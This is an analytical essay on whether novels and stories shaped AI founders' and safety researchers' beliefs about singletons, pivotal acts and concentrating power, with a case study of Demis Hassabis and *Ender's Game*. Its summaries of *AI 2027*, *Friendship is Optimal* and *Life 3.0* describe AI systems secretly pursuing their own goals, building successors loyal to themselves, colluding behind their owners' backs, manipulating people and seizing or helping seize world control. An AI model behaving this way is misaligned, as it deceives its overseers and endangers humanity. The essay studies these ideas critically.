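# Fiction and AI researchers' beliefs about seizing and concentrating power

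## The question, and the ideas about power it concerns

Demis Hassabis co-founded the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory DeepMind in 2010. According to *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of him, he identifies with Ender Wiggin, the child strategist who saves the world in the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*. Mallaby also reports that Hassabis thought a single project offered the best chance of safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

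The question is whether stories about a gifted few who rescue or rule the world have shaped what AI researchers and laboratory founders believe about power. This includes their beliefs about whether one company, state or machine will end up controlling advanced AI, whether that would be good, and who should try for it. Someone can think such control is likely and still dread it. These beliefs can also change while a person's favourite books stay the same. According to the notes to an interview with Mallaby on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, Hassabis used to think that one laboratory could carry the burden of making AGI safe, but now thinks only governments can solve the problem.

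### The communities and the laboratories

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, forums and organisations that work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked for many years at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer. Both treated AGI as an existential risk, meaning a danger to humanity's survival or its whole future. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort, has since strongly influenced the field's direction.

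The rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with the AI safety community, formed around LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Rationalists try to reason more accurately using probability theory and research on cognitive bias. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan-fiction novel serialised from 2010 to 2015. In a 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they described close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that members come to think alike.

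Three laboratories come up repeatedly in the debate. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to Google's effort, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Mallaby said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that every early laboratory began with people saying "we mustn't destroy humanity".

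### Four terms for control over advanced AI

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition leaves open what the agency is and how it came to power. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also counts a moral code, provided it spreads everywhere and enforces itself. Such a code might require its followers to favour one another, which would give holdouts a selfish reason to join once enough people had adopted it.

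A treaty could therefore create a singleton without anyone seizing power. Suppose that every state agreed to set up a common authority over weapons, territory and advanced AI, with enough force behind it that no member could break away. That would be a singleton, and every government in it would have consented. (A treaty on AI alone might fall short, because a singleton has to control the major features of its domain and not just one technology.)

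The argument for a singleton is that it might solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve together. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonise space. A singleton created in advance might also protect against a power grab, in which one state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else. The argument against is that "all the eggs are in one basket". A badly run state falls behind its competitors, loses people to emigration and may be invaded, and its citizens can see that others live better. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Bostrom forecast that life originating on Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but he held that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

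People who write about AI laboratories often use "singleton" more loosely. In the notes to the Hidden Forces podcast episode *Demis Hassabis and the Quest for Superintelligence*, it refers to a scenario in which one safety-minded laboratory develops AGI on behalf of all humanity. That laboratory would be the only one building AGI, but governments, courts and armies would still have power over it, so it would not yet be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

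To get from there to a singleton by its own efforts, the laboratory would need a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. The holder may choose not to use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some people cite this as a decisive strategic advantage, or close to one. The example is debatable, because the Americans had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had already survived losing a great deal of territory and industry to Germany. If the advantage was decisive, the United States did not use it to take over the world, and no singleton followed.

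*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the holder must also be able to keep its position indefinitely. It also explains why even approaching such a lead could be dangerous, because rival governments might fear for their countries' survival and risk nuclear war to stop the leader. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how an advantage could become permanent dominance. The leader would use threats or military force to stop all other AI programmes, after which nobody could catch up.

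A *pivotal act* is a one-time action that permanently removes the danger from everyone else's AI projects. People usually imagine using the first powerful AI to do it. The standard example, recorded in the wiki entry *Pivotal act*, is to build self-replicating nanoscale machines and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which most AI systems run. This would take enormous power for a short time, but the team could then dismantle the machines and not remain in charge of anything, though others might not trust a team with that ability to stop there.

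Researchers have also used "pivotal act" more broadly, for any action that decisively improves humanity's long-term prospects, and some of these acts don't involve attacking anyone. In one example, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed to work out how to make AI safe before somebody builds a dangerous one. In one month, each copy would have more than eight hundred years to think. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What you Think they are*, complained that many people hear "pivotal act" and think of a plan to take over the world with AGI.

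The confusion is understandable, because the version people argue about most does involve force. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) wrote that he had heard dozens of people argue that the first team to build safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others, and that at least a dozen of those he had met were not joking. He added that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold this view. These are one well-connected researcher's impressions, not a survey, but they are a reason to distinguish the beliefs of the surrounding communities from those of the laboratories.

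*Power concentration* here means the gathering of political, military or economic control in very few hands through AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an extreme case in which a single country, company or person ends up with almost all global power. Power concentration need not begin with a coup. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, illustrates this in *Extreme power concentration* with a fictional company called Apex AI. Apex holds three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees all American AI development, and it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. AI companies come to provide most federal tax revenue. By 2035 the executives of Apex and a partner firm could seize the council outright, but they don't need to, because AI systems under their control already draft most of its proposals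 and filter what the other members read.

A coup can also succeed without producing extreme power concentration, because it gives the plotters control of only one government, and 80,000 Hours points out that no institution today makes all the important decisions in the world. Extreme concentration is also different from a singleton. If two hostile states were each controlled by a few people with AI-run armies, power would be extremely concentrated, but there would be no singleton. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, but billions of voters would share power within it. These distinctions apply to novels as well, since a story whose hero destroys a dangerous machine and then retires bears on different beliefs from one whose hero becomes emperor.

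### What "fiction shapes beliefs" could mean

In the most direct sense, fiction influences beliefs when a story changes a reader's mind. For example, a student who has never thought about world government might read a novel in which a wise elite runs the planet and become more willing to accept such an arrangement. To show that the novel caused this change, experimenters would randomly assign people to read it or something else, then compare their beliefs afterward and ideally again some months later. Random assignment keeps readers from choosing the book themselves.

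When people choose their own books, a story may attract those who already held the belief. This selection effect can make a belief more common in a community without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people in a field favour a single AGI project, and that a popular novel then brings in 50 newcomers, half of whom favoured such a project before they read it. Support in the field rises from 20 to 30 per cent. A later survey would also find the belief more common among the novel's readers than among their colleagues, just as if the novel had persuaded them. Only information about what the readers believed beforehand could distinguish selection from persuasion. It might come from surveys that follow the same people for years or, failing that, from dated writing such as old forum posts.

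A story can also give a group vocabulary and examples. People who have all read the same book can name a character or a scene instead of explaining an idea at length. Such references are easy to find in forum posts and papers. It is much harder to establish that they influence what people believe, since a reference may be shorthand for a conclusion that the group reached by argument. One test would be to present the same proposal with and without its fictional label and see whether people judge it differently. It would also help to compare the views of members who have read the book with those of members who haven't.

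A story may instead affect which options come to mind, without changing a person's stated beliefs. Someone who knows dozens of plots in which a small team saves the world, and hardly any in which a treaty does, may think of the small team first. Experimenters could look for this by having people read different stories and then list, without being given suggestions, all the ways they can think of to deal with a dangerous AI project. Technical terms might have a similar effect. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific* objected that the phrase "pivotal act" nudges people towards heroic actions, and argued that complex systems mostly become safer in other ways.

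It can be hard to tell whether people have failed to imagine an option or have considered and rejected it. Critch argued that people who favour forcible pivotal acts wrongly assume that a laboratory must do everything itself, when it could show its evidence to influential outsiders and help them to regulate. A commenter replied that these people had not made this mistake and were just much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions to act. Neither mentioned fiction, but their disagreement could be tested. If Critch is right, reminding people of the other options should change some minds, whereas if the commenter is right, only evidence that governments respond to warnings will do so.

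There are three main views about the role of fiction. The first is that founders and researchers learned from stories to expect that a brilliant few would control the decisive technology, and to hope to be among them. The second is that people reasoned their way to their positions first and then used stories to illustrate them. The third is that fiction helps people see the dangers of power, including the power they hold themselves. No known study has directly measured how fiction affects what AI researchers believe about power, so the evidence has to come from biographies, the researchers' own writing and research on other groups of readers.

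## What the stories popular in AI safety say about taking power

Seven works, or groups of works, have known readers among AI researchers or the founders of the laboratories. Two are by Yudkowsky: HPMOR and his invented world of dath ilan. The others are Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987 to 2012), the opening tale of the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), the online novella *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), and *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story. Their plots show what readers could have absorbed about power, but not whether anyone did. These are well-known examples rather than a representative sample of what people in the field read.

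### The case for one strong leader in HPMOR

LessWrong hosts the full text of Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The *More Info* page on the novel's website directs readers who want to know everything Harry knows to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. In this version, Harry's aunt has married a scientist, and Harry arrives at Hogwarts, the school for wizards, wanting to run experiments on magic.

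Professor Quirrell, who teaches defence against dark magic, makes the novel's most explicit argument about power. He has three student armies fight mock battles and refuses to ban traitors. One battle involves so many betrayals that the last soldier standing shoots himself and all three armies finish on 254 points. Quirrell then tells the school that their parents behaved just as badly in a real war. The dark wizard Voldemort and about fifty followers, the Death Eaters, nearly conquered a country of thousands. He argues that they could do this because each Death Eater bore the Dark Mark, which allowed Voldemort to punish disloyalty with death and slackness with pain. He proposes that the whole country unite behind one person as strong as Voldemort but "honorable and pure", and accept that person's Mark.

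Harry answers in public that a country trying to stop a few traitors can do itself more harm than the traitors would have done. He adds that people who value unity above everything can never change a stupid rule, because the first person to object will always seem disloyal. In private he is blunter, bringing up the Italian fascists and calling a single leader a "single point of failure", because an enemy who gained control of the leader would control everyone. He says the purpose of elections is to keep politicians too frightened of the voters to behave like dictators, not to find the best person.

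Quirrell replies that the elected Minister of Magic is a buffoon controlled by a rich Death Eater, who also controls the main newspaper, and that in the last war powerful wizards did the fighting while elected ministers were irrelevant. Little in the rest of the novel contradicts this account of wizarding politics. A reader could easily conclude that Quirrell is right about the voters and that only his proposed solution is wrong.

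Much later, Harry learns that Quirrell is Voldemort. Born Tom Riddle, he had invented two roles for himself, the Dark Lord Voldemort and a heroic opponent, David Monroe. He planned for Monroe to defeat the Death Eaters and then take over a grateful country. He abandoned that plan but kept playing Voldemort because he liked ordering the Death Eaters about. The book's clearest warning about power is that the man calling for unity under a strong leader had staged the emergency that was supposed to justify it.

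### Heroic responsibility

The rationalist community also took the phrase "heroic responsibility" from the novel. LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* entry defines it as "the responsibility to get the job done no matter what", without shifting any of that responsibility on to others. Harry introduces the idea in chapter 75, when his closest friend, Hermione Granger, is trying to protect other girls from bullies. She thinks she has done her part once she has told a teacher. Harry disagrees: "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He doesn't accept the excuse that you followed the rules, that someone else was in charge or that you tried your best.

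This is a claim about blame, made in a scene with small stakes, and it doesn't imply that anyone should rule. But the principle applies at any scale, and it removes most of the ordinary reasons for deferring to an authority. If you expect the authority to fail, you will be to blame for its failure, so you have a reason to bypass it. The principle can also favour restraint, because a person who is to blame for everything is also to blame for the damage done by meddling. If stepping in would make matters worse, heroic responsibility means staying out, but the person making that judgement already wants to step in.

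Yudkowsky has Hermione reject the idea at the end of the book. After she has died and come back to life, Harry encourages her to go on being a hero, and she tells him that it feels like her arguments with Quirrell. Quirrell had told her that he was once a hero and gave up because people did not help him enough. She decides to stop thinking in heroic terms, since there are "just people who do what they can". She still accepts a mission to destroy the Dementors, the creatures that guard the wizards' prison. Harry manipulates her by letting her believe that she is risking her life, without mentioning that he has a magical safeguard against her death.

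### Dangerous knowledge

In HPMOR, magic can destroy the world, and some of the plot concerns who may know how. The Interdict of Merlin, an ancient magical restriction, stops wizards from writing down powerful spells. In *Chapter 25*, Harry thinks it plausible that the lost civilisation of Atlantis blew itself up before the Interdict existed. su3su2u1's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review* gave the novel one and a half stars out of five but listed the Interdict among its clever ideas.

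Harry at first wants to share magic. Near the end, he is about to order preparations for revealing it to ordinary people and healing them on a mass scale, and for denying healing to anyone who opposes the plan. He physically cannot give the order, because Voldemort had earlier forced him to take an Unbreakable Vow, a magical promise that stops him from risking the world's survival. Harry realises that if six billion people were thinking up uses for magic, somebody would eventually produce antimatter or something worse. He later admits to himself that without the Vow he would have explained the danger away and ended the world.

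Harry's situation is easy to compare to publishing research on dangerous technology. He is saved by a constraint that somebody else put on him in advance and that he can't remove, not by a regulator, public debate or his own cleverness. That is a useful idea about people who hold great power, but the constraint still leaves the secret with Harry and a very small circle.

### How Harry ends up in charge

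Yudkowsky paused the serial when Harry was naked and surrounded by Voldemort and 36 Death Eaters, and gave readers sixty hours to find a way out. If they failed, they would get a shorter, sadder ending. Hugging Face's *hpmor / data /processed /chapters.json* reproduces the rules of this "final exam" along with the closing chapters. Harry had to succeed by his own efforts, without being rescued ("The cavalry is not coming") and without anyone persuading Voldemort to be good. Harry escapes by forming carbon wires too thin to see, looping them around the Death Eaters' necks and pulling them tight. The dead include the father of his friend Draco Malfoy. Harry then wipes most of Voldemort's memories and turns him into a jewel.

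In *Chapter 119* of HPMOR, Harry learns what he has inherited from Dumbledore, the headmaster and leader of the Wizengamot, the wizards' parliament and court. Dumbledore had listened to every prophecy on record and concluded that the world was doomed, but that the prophecies about Harry contained loopholes. He secretly gambled everything on those loopholes, and let Voldemort hear one of the prophecies, knowing that Harry's parents would die as a result. His farewell letter compares the world's peoples to the king in chess, the one piece too valuable to trade for anything, and tells Harry to know what his other pieces are worth and play to win. He leaves Harry his fortune, the most powerful wand in existence, command of a private resistance group and the office that controls the Wizengamot.

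Amelia Bones, the head of magical law enforcement, had expected to take over that office, and she protests that no eleven-year-old should have it. The headmistress suggests a regency in which Bones will run the Wizengamot. Harry tells Bones that he may some day have to give her an order, and that he might take direct control if she refuses. The regency lasts until he says it is over. Only the four people in the room know about it, and the public thinks Bones is in charge.

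Harry uses this power within minutes. He announces that Azkaban, a prison that torments its inmates, will close, and when Bones doubts that the Wizengamot will agree, he says its view doesn't matter. He founds a hospital around a magical stone that can restore about 360 people a day to youth and full health. If politicians try to tax or regulate the stone, Hogwarts will leave Britain and become its own country. When Bones discovers during the meeting that an innocent man has spent ten years in Azkaban, Harry makes her wait until he has finished giving instructions before she frees the man. She tells Harry he should not try to be this person at his age.

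How far Yudkowsky endorses any of this is debatable. In his preface, which appears in Czech translation at archetypal.cz, he warns that characters' opinions outside science may not be his and that not everything the hero does is wise. Bones makes a good case against Harry, and Harry calls himself a walking catastrophe. The plot presents him more favorably than the dialogue does. His orders would end torture and save lives, and the book finishes before anybody has to live with a boy who can secretly overrule parliament. Harry, whom the reader has come to like, holds concentrated power that few people know about, but he does not rule the world, so this is not a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

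### Deceived agents in *Ender's Game* and the Culture novels

Unlike Harry, Ender Wiggin does not know what he is doing. Hassabis identifies with Ender, according to Mallaby's biography. In Card's novel, an international space fleet recruits gifted children to fight an insect-like alien species that has attacked humanity before. The officers isolate Ender and push him to exhaustion. At the end of his training, he commands battles that he believes are simulated. In the last one he destroys the enemy's home planet with a tactic that seems forbidden, and the adults then tell him that the battles were real.

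Ender's commanders lied to him because they wanted someone with enough empathy to understand the aliens and predict their moves, and they thought such a person would refuse to wipe them out if he knew he was doing it. Ender later discovers that the aliens had not realized that individual humans could think, and that once they understood this, they did not intend to attack again. He writes a book in the voice of the dead species and sets out to find a home for its one surviving queen. Anyone who wants to be like Ender is choosing a hero whose victory turned out to be a crime planned by other people. The attack resembles a pivotal act, except that the danger had already passed. Ender gains no political power from it.

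Card gives the political ambitions to Ender's brother and sister, Peter and Valentine, who are also brilliant children. They write essays on the computer networks under the names Locke and Demosthenes. Nobody knows their age, so adults judge them on their arguments. They win large followings and the attention of governments. Peter was cruel as a small boy, and Valentine partly hopes to restrain him. Peter eventually becomes Hegemon, the leader of the world, and brings peace, after winning over readers who didn't know who Locke was. This is the gentlest route to power in these stories, and the only one that someone who writes online might think of copying.

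Banks's Culture is a galactic society in which machines far more intelligent than people, called Minds, run almost everything. Elon Musk named SpaceX's landing platforms after Culture ships, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed one of the novels in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Citizens need no money, live for centuries and can do more or less what they like, including leave. They vote on some large questions. The Minds could overpower the citizens at any time but don't, because they enjoy looking after them. Banks rarely dwells on how the Minds came to rule, so readers see a comfortable life under machine rule long after the struggle for control has ended.

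The drama comes from the Culture's dealings with other societies. Its covert service, Special Circumstances, manipulates less advanced ones to make them kinder. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails Gurgeh, a champion player of board games, into visiting the Empire of Azad, where an enormously complex game determines who becomes emperor. Gurgeh plays so well that the empire falls apart, and he finds out only afterwards that Special Circumstances had intended this. Banks makes Azad so sadistic that few readers will regret its fall. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture had interfered in Chelgrian politics to weaken the caste system, but accidentally set off a civil war that killed billions. Some Chelgrians then plan to massacre Culture citizens in revenge.

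Banks clearly liked the Culture, but he also kept writing about the people it used. Some critics think technology founders noticed the Culture's luxury but missed the novels' politics. The novels contain an argument for intervention by a wise elite, but it depends on Banks's assumptions that the Minds are reliably benevolent and that the Culture is so rich it has nothing to gain from conquest.

### Taking over with AI

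Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI safety, and Musk endorsed his book *Life 3.0*. In the book's tale, a secret group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI called Prometheus that is very good at designing better AI. The team keeps it cut off from the internet for fear that it will escape. Prometheus first earns money by doing small online tasks, then by making films and television programmes that sell all over the world. The team brings its inventions to market through shell companies, so that outsiders see a technological boom and don't suspect a common source.

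The team uses the money to buy influence. It sets up trusted news channels, which calm international conflicts and gradually move public opinion towards a programme that includes democracy, free trade, lower taxes and smaller armies. Friendly politicians win elections. National governments shrink, and companies the team controls provide schools and other services instead. In the end a single power, backed by Prometheus, runs the planet for the first time.

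The Omega Team creates a singleton without a coup or a war. People keep voting, watching the news and choosing what to buy, but nobody ever asks them whether they want the Omega Team to govern the world. Tegmark makes the results attractive, with more wealth and less war. He offers the tale as a thought experiment, and later in the book he considers versions in which Prometheus escapes or somebody uses it to set up a tyranny, but people who read only the opening see just the appealing version.

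In *Friendship is Optimal*, the AI itself is in charge. The author, who writes as Iceman, announced the story on LessWrong. A programmer called Hanna has worked out how to build general AI and fears that others, including the military, will use her published ideas carelessly, so she hurries to build a safe one herself. A toy company that wants an online game based on *My Little Pony* funds the work, and she therefore instructs her AI, Princess Celestia, to "satisfy values through friendship and ponies". She also forbids it to upload people's minds into the game, or alter those minds, without their permission.

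Celestia obeys both instructions. It invites people to move into the game permanently as ponies, and it persuades them with superhuman skill by finding out what each person lacks and offering it. As more people leave, life outside becomes harder, which persuades others to follow. When nobody is left on Earth, Celestia takes the planet apart to build more computers, then spreads through space, destroying alien life that doesn't fit its definition of a human. The people inside are happy. Readers have disagreed about whether the story describes a paradise or a catastrophe, and Iceman supports both readings. Hanna reasons that somebody careless will soon build such an AI, so somebody careful must build it first, which resembles the argument for a forcible pivotal act. She succeeds, and her small mistakes about what to ask for become permanent.

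### Secrecy with public support, and a committee

Dath ilan is the only society in the group that deals with a danger like advanced AI through its ordinary institutions. Yudkowsky describes it most fully in *Project Lawful*, a very long online story that he began writing with a co-author in 2021 and has excerpted on LessWrong. Dath ilan's people reason and cooperate well. They choose representatives through several layers of delegation, use prediction markets to inform policy, and hold an annual festival where they practise overthrowing the government.

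The people of dath ilan have also agreed to forget their past. Some generations ago they sealed off their history, and they have held back the development of computers. Most citizens know that their past is hidden, but not why. A highly trained order called the Keepers looks after knowledge that the rest of the population is better off without, and a secret project is trying to make AI safe. Yudkowsky presents this as what a sane world would do. The citizens consent to the secrecy in general but can't judge the reasons for it, so the arrangement is only as good as the Keepers. The festival is meant as a safeguard, but it's hard for citizens to know when to overthrow a government if they can't find out what it is hiding.

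Keltham, the hero of *Project Lawful*, comes from dath ilan, the most cooperative society Yudkowsky could imagine. He wakes up in a world with magic, gods and a real Hell. When he understands what happens in Hell, he sets out to destroy that whole universe unless its gods put a stop to it. Someone from a very cooperative society thus threatens everybody once he is away from the institutions he trusts.

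*AI 2027* is closer to a forecast than a novel. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with four co-authors, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly recommended it. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds Agent-4, an AI that secretly pursues its own goals. After a whistleblower reveals evidence of this, a small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is close behind. The story has two endings, which depend on how the committee votes.

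In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor makes itself useful to politicians and generals. The American and Chinese AIs then make a deal without their owners' knowledge, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside experts and builds AI that humans can control. That AI negotiates with its Chinese counterpart, which betrays its own government. An uprising supported by drones topples the Chinese leadership, elections follow, and a world federal government forms that the United States effectively controls.

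The happier outcome therefore also comes close to a singleton, and reaching it depends on a committee whose members could have used the AI to seize power for themselves. *AI 2027* discusses that danger and states that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. Like Tegmark's story, it leaves a great deal to a few people in one company, but unlike Tegmark's, it makes the reader worry about this.

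### What the stories have in common

| Story | Who takes or holds power | Means | Consent | Does it work? | Cost | Author's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPMOR | Harry, following Dumbledore's plan | Kills his enemies and inherits an office | Three officials know; the public does not | Yes, up to where the book stops | The Death Eaters' lives; a secret ruler | Mostly sympathetic, with warnings |
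| *Ender's Game*: the war | Fleet officers, through Ender | Trick a child into destroying a planet | Ender doesn't know | Yes, against a threat that had passed | Almost an entire species | Regret |
| *Ender's Game*: Peter | Peter, with Valentine's help | Essays under false names | Readers agree without knowing the writer | Yes | A cruel boy gains control of the world | Largely favourable |
| Culture novels | The Minds and Special Circumstances | Good government at home, covert action abroad | Citizens accept it; other societies have no say | Usually | Billions of dead Chelgrians | Favourable but uneasy |
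| *Life 3.0* | A team inside a company | AI-run businesses, media and politics | Nobody outside the team knows | Yes | Governments lose their power | Open question |
| *Friendship is Optimal* | Celestia, an AI | Persuasion and uploading | Each person agrees, under manipulation | Yes | Earth and alien life | Ambivalent |
| Dath ilan | Elected government and Keepers | General agreement, then secrecy | Citizens accept secrecy without the reasons | So far | Its own history; slower technology | Approval |
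| *AI 2027*: race | AIs with their own goals | Deception, then mass killing | None | Yes, for the AIs | Almost every human life | Horror |
| *AI 2027*: slowdown | A small American committee | Controllable AI and a deal with a rival AI | Voters have little influence | Yes | A few people hold enormous power | Relief, without a recommendation |

A few characters decide the outcome in nearly all of these plots. Most of the plots also depend on a single irreversible event, such as the fight in the graveyard, Ender's last battle or the committee's vote. Peter's rise and the Omega Team's takeover are slower, but even the Omega Team depends on one breakthrough that no competitor matches. Novelists have reasons unrelated to politics for building plots like this, since a story about hundreds of delegates amending a treaty over many years would be hard to sell.

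Only some of the stories have foolish or absent institutions. The Wizengamot is corrupt, and the governments in *Life 3.0* and *Friendship is Optimal* are no match for a machine. But Ender's fleet is frightening because it is so capable, and the Culture and dath ilan both work well. Deception, however, appears in all seven stories. Whoever holds the decisive power hides something essential from the people it affects, and in most of them the author gives a respectable reason for doing so. A reader looking for a shared lesson could find better support for "the public can't be told" than for "governments are useless".

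The stories differ on whether the person or machine that wins can be trusted. Harry and the Minds have good intentions, which mostly prevail. Hanna also means well, but this doesn't save her from a badly worded instruction. *Friendship is Optimal* and the race ending of *AI 2027*, the two stories that focus on AI whose makers got its goals wrong, give the grimmest picture of handing over control. Both came from writers involved with the AI safety community, so that community's own fiction includes some of the strongest warnings against the takeovers that other stories make attractive.

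The stories also differ in what restrains those who take power. Harry is bound by his Vow and Celestia by Hanna's rule about permission, while the Omega Team answers to nobody. No one in any of the seven stories wins decisive power and then hands all of it to an institution that could refuse them. Harry comes closest, with a regency, but he can cancel it at any time.

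## The view that stories gave AI's founders a template

Early in his research for *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby arranged dinner with Demis Hassabis, who told him to first read *Ender's Game* and *The Fabric of Reality*, by the physicist David Deutsch. According to Mallaby's account in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), he read the novel, about a boy who saves humanity from aliens, and wondered whether Hassabis could really see himself that way and would admit it to his biographer. At dinner Hassabis said of the novel, "that's really how I see myself". He had given it to his wife so that she would understand him better.

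In the biography, Mallaby connects Ender with Hassabis's hope for a single AGI project, which Mallaby calls a "singleton". Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby calls this a "mash-up" of Ender's secret space station and the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. He says the idea came up in conversation from time to time. The passage appears in *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography.

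Mallaby also has a general reason for thinking science fiction mattered. When Hassabis and his partners founded DeepMind in 2010, AI could not even recognise a cat in a photograph. People who expected superintelligence had extrapolated the growth of computing power to a date when machines would match the brain, but they could not work out from this what the machines, or the world around them, would be like. In The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?*, Mallaby said that on those questions "all the ideas came from science fiction". DeepMind's founders looked for their first investors among people at the Singularity Summits, conferences for believers in superintelligence, because hardly anyone else would listen. Hassabis kept some distance from this crowd. When a journalist asked whether he was a singularitarian, he replied that it "feels a bit Californian to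 me".

This argument rests on more than a list of founders' favourite books. Nobody had ever seen a superintelligent machine, so founders couldn't study existing ones the way a bridge designer studies bridges, but novels described life with one in detail. Only a few people were making the decisions, so what one of them imagined could matter a great deal. Hassabis also acted on his belief that the field should work together. When he sold DeepMind to Google, he bargained for a committee to oversee its AI, and he invited Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a committee meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. They listened to DeepMind's plans and then, according to Mallaby, double-crossed him by backing OpenAI. If a novel helped convince Hassabis that everyone should work together, it had some effect on how the AI race began.

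### Did *Ender's Game* shape the plan?

To show that a story shaped somebody's decision, a biographer needs evidence that the person encountered the story before forming the belief behind the decision. The person should also credit the story with that belief, since saying that they love the story isn't enough. Finally, the biographer needs some reason to think that the person would have decided differently without it.

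A novel can't have inspired a decision made before the person read it. Showing that the reading came first isn't enough to establish influence, since people read many books before any decision. Personal testimony is useful, but people misremember, and a founder talking to a biographer has an image to protect. Whether someone would have made the same decision without the novel is always a matter of judgement, though it helps to know whether people who never mention the book reached the same decision. Good evidence does sometimes exist. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, left his own account of reading an H. G. Wells novel about atomic bombs before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

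Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis read *Ender's Game* at about 30 and had been determined to build superintelligence since he was about 17. *Book Review*, a sceptical essay on the biography in the newsletter Millicosm, places his first reading around the time of his doctorate, which he finished shortly before founding DeepMind. The host of the Progress Network interview described the novel as a childhood love, which doesn't fit these dates. On Mallaby's dates, the novel can't have given Hassabis the ambition to build AI, but it could have influenced his ideas about who should build it. He may have read it before he came to believe in a single project, but it is unclear when he formed that belief.

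Hassabis credits a different book with convincing him that he could build AI. In his late teens he read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter's non-fiction book about minds, mathematics and machines. The argument that impressed him, in Mallaby's summary, was that the brain runs on ones and zeros, so a big enough computer should be able to do whatever a brain does. When Hassabis talks about Ender, he emphasises effort. He told Mallaby that you have to give everything to your mission, and that this was why he stayed up until four in the morning thinking about AI. Mallaby believes that he liked the image of a boy who sacrifices everything to master his craft and stands up to bullies. Mallaby does not report Hassabis saying in either interview that the novel taught him to favour a single laboratory. Hassabis also gave the novel to his wife, which suggests he thought it described the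 man he already was.

Ferriss asked Mallaby whether Hassabis would have built DeepMind if he had never read *Ender's Game*, and Mallaby replied that he "would've done AI anyway". The novel could still have influenced Hassabis's view of who should build AGI, because someone can be determined to build it and still be undecided about whether one team or many should try.

The Manhattan Project is a strong alternative to the novel as the template for Hassabis's imagined centre. The American government gathered leading physicists at an isolated site, kept their work secret and had a working bomb in under three years. Hassabis's centre is much more like that site than like Ender's space station, where officers train children to fight and nobody invents anything. Sam Altman cited the same precedent in May 2015, when he emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then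 ran, should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". In another email a month later, which also didn't mention a novel, he proposed that a foundation should own the technology, and that he, Musk and three other people should decide how to use it whenever the right use wasn't obvious.

Neither precedent explains why a private company should be in charge, since a government ran the Manhattan Project and a military fleet runs Ender's school. Mallaby's explanation is that Hassabis would happily have built AGI at a university, but he couldn't do it there, so he had to start a company. According to Hidden Forces, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 destroyed any remaining hope of a singleton. Hassabis told Mallaby how much he identified with Ender at roughly the same time, so his attachment to the character did not depend on the plan for a singleton.

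The comparison with the space station may also partly reflect Mallaby's taste. His chapter titles include "Destiny", "The Jedi" and "Out of Eden". In the last of these chapters, he writes that, to believers in the singleton, the founding of OpenAI was the Fall, the moment when the serpent entered the garden. This is not evidence that Hassabis got the idea of a single laboratory from Genesis. Mallaby thinks that people in AI turn to religious language because they find the subject too mysterious to understand. One of his examples is Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who burned an effigy of a malign AI at a staff retreat. People may turn to science fiction for the same reason, whatever they already believe.

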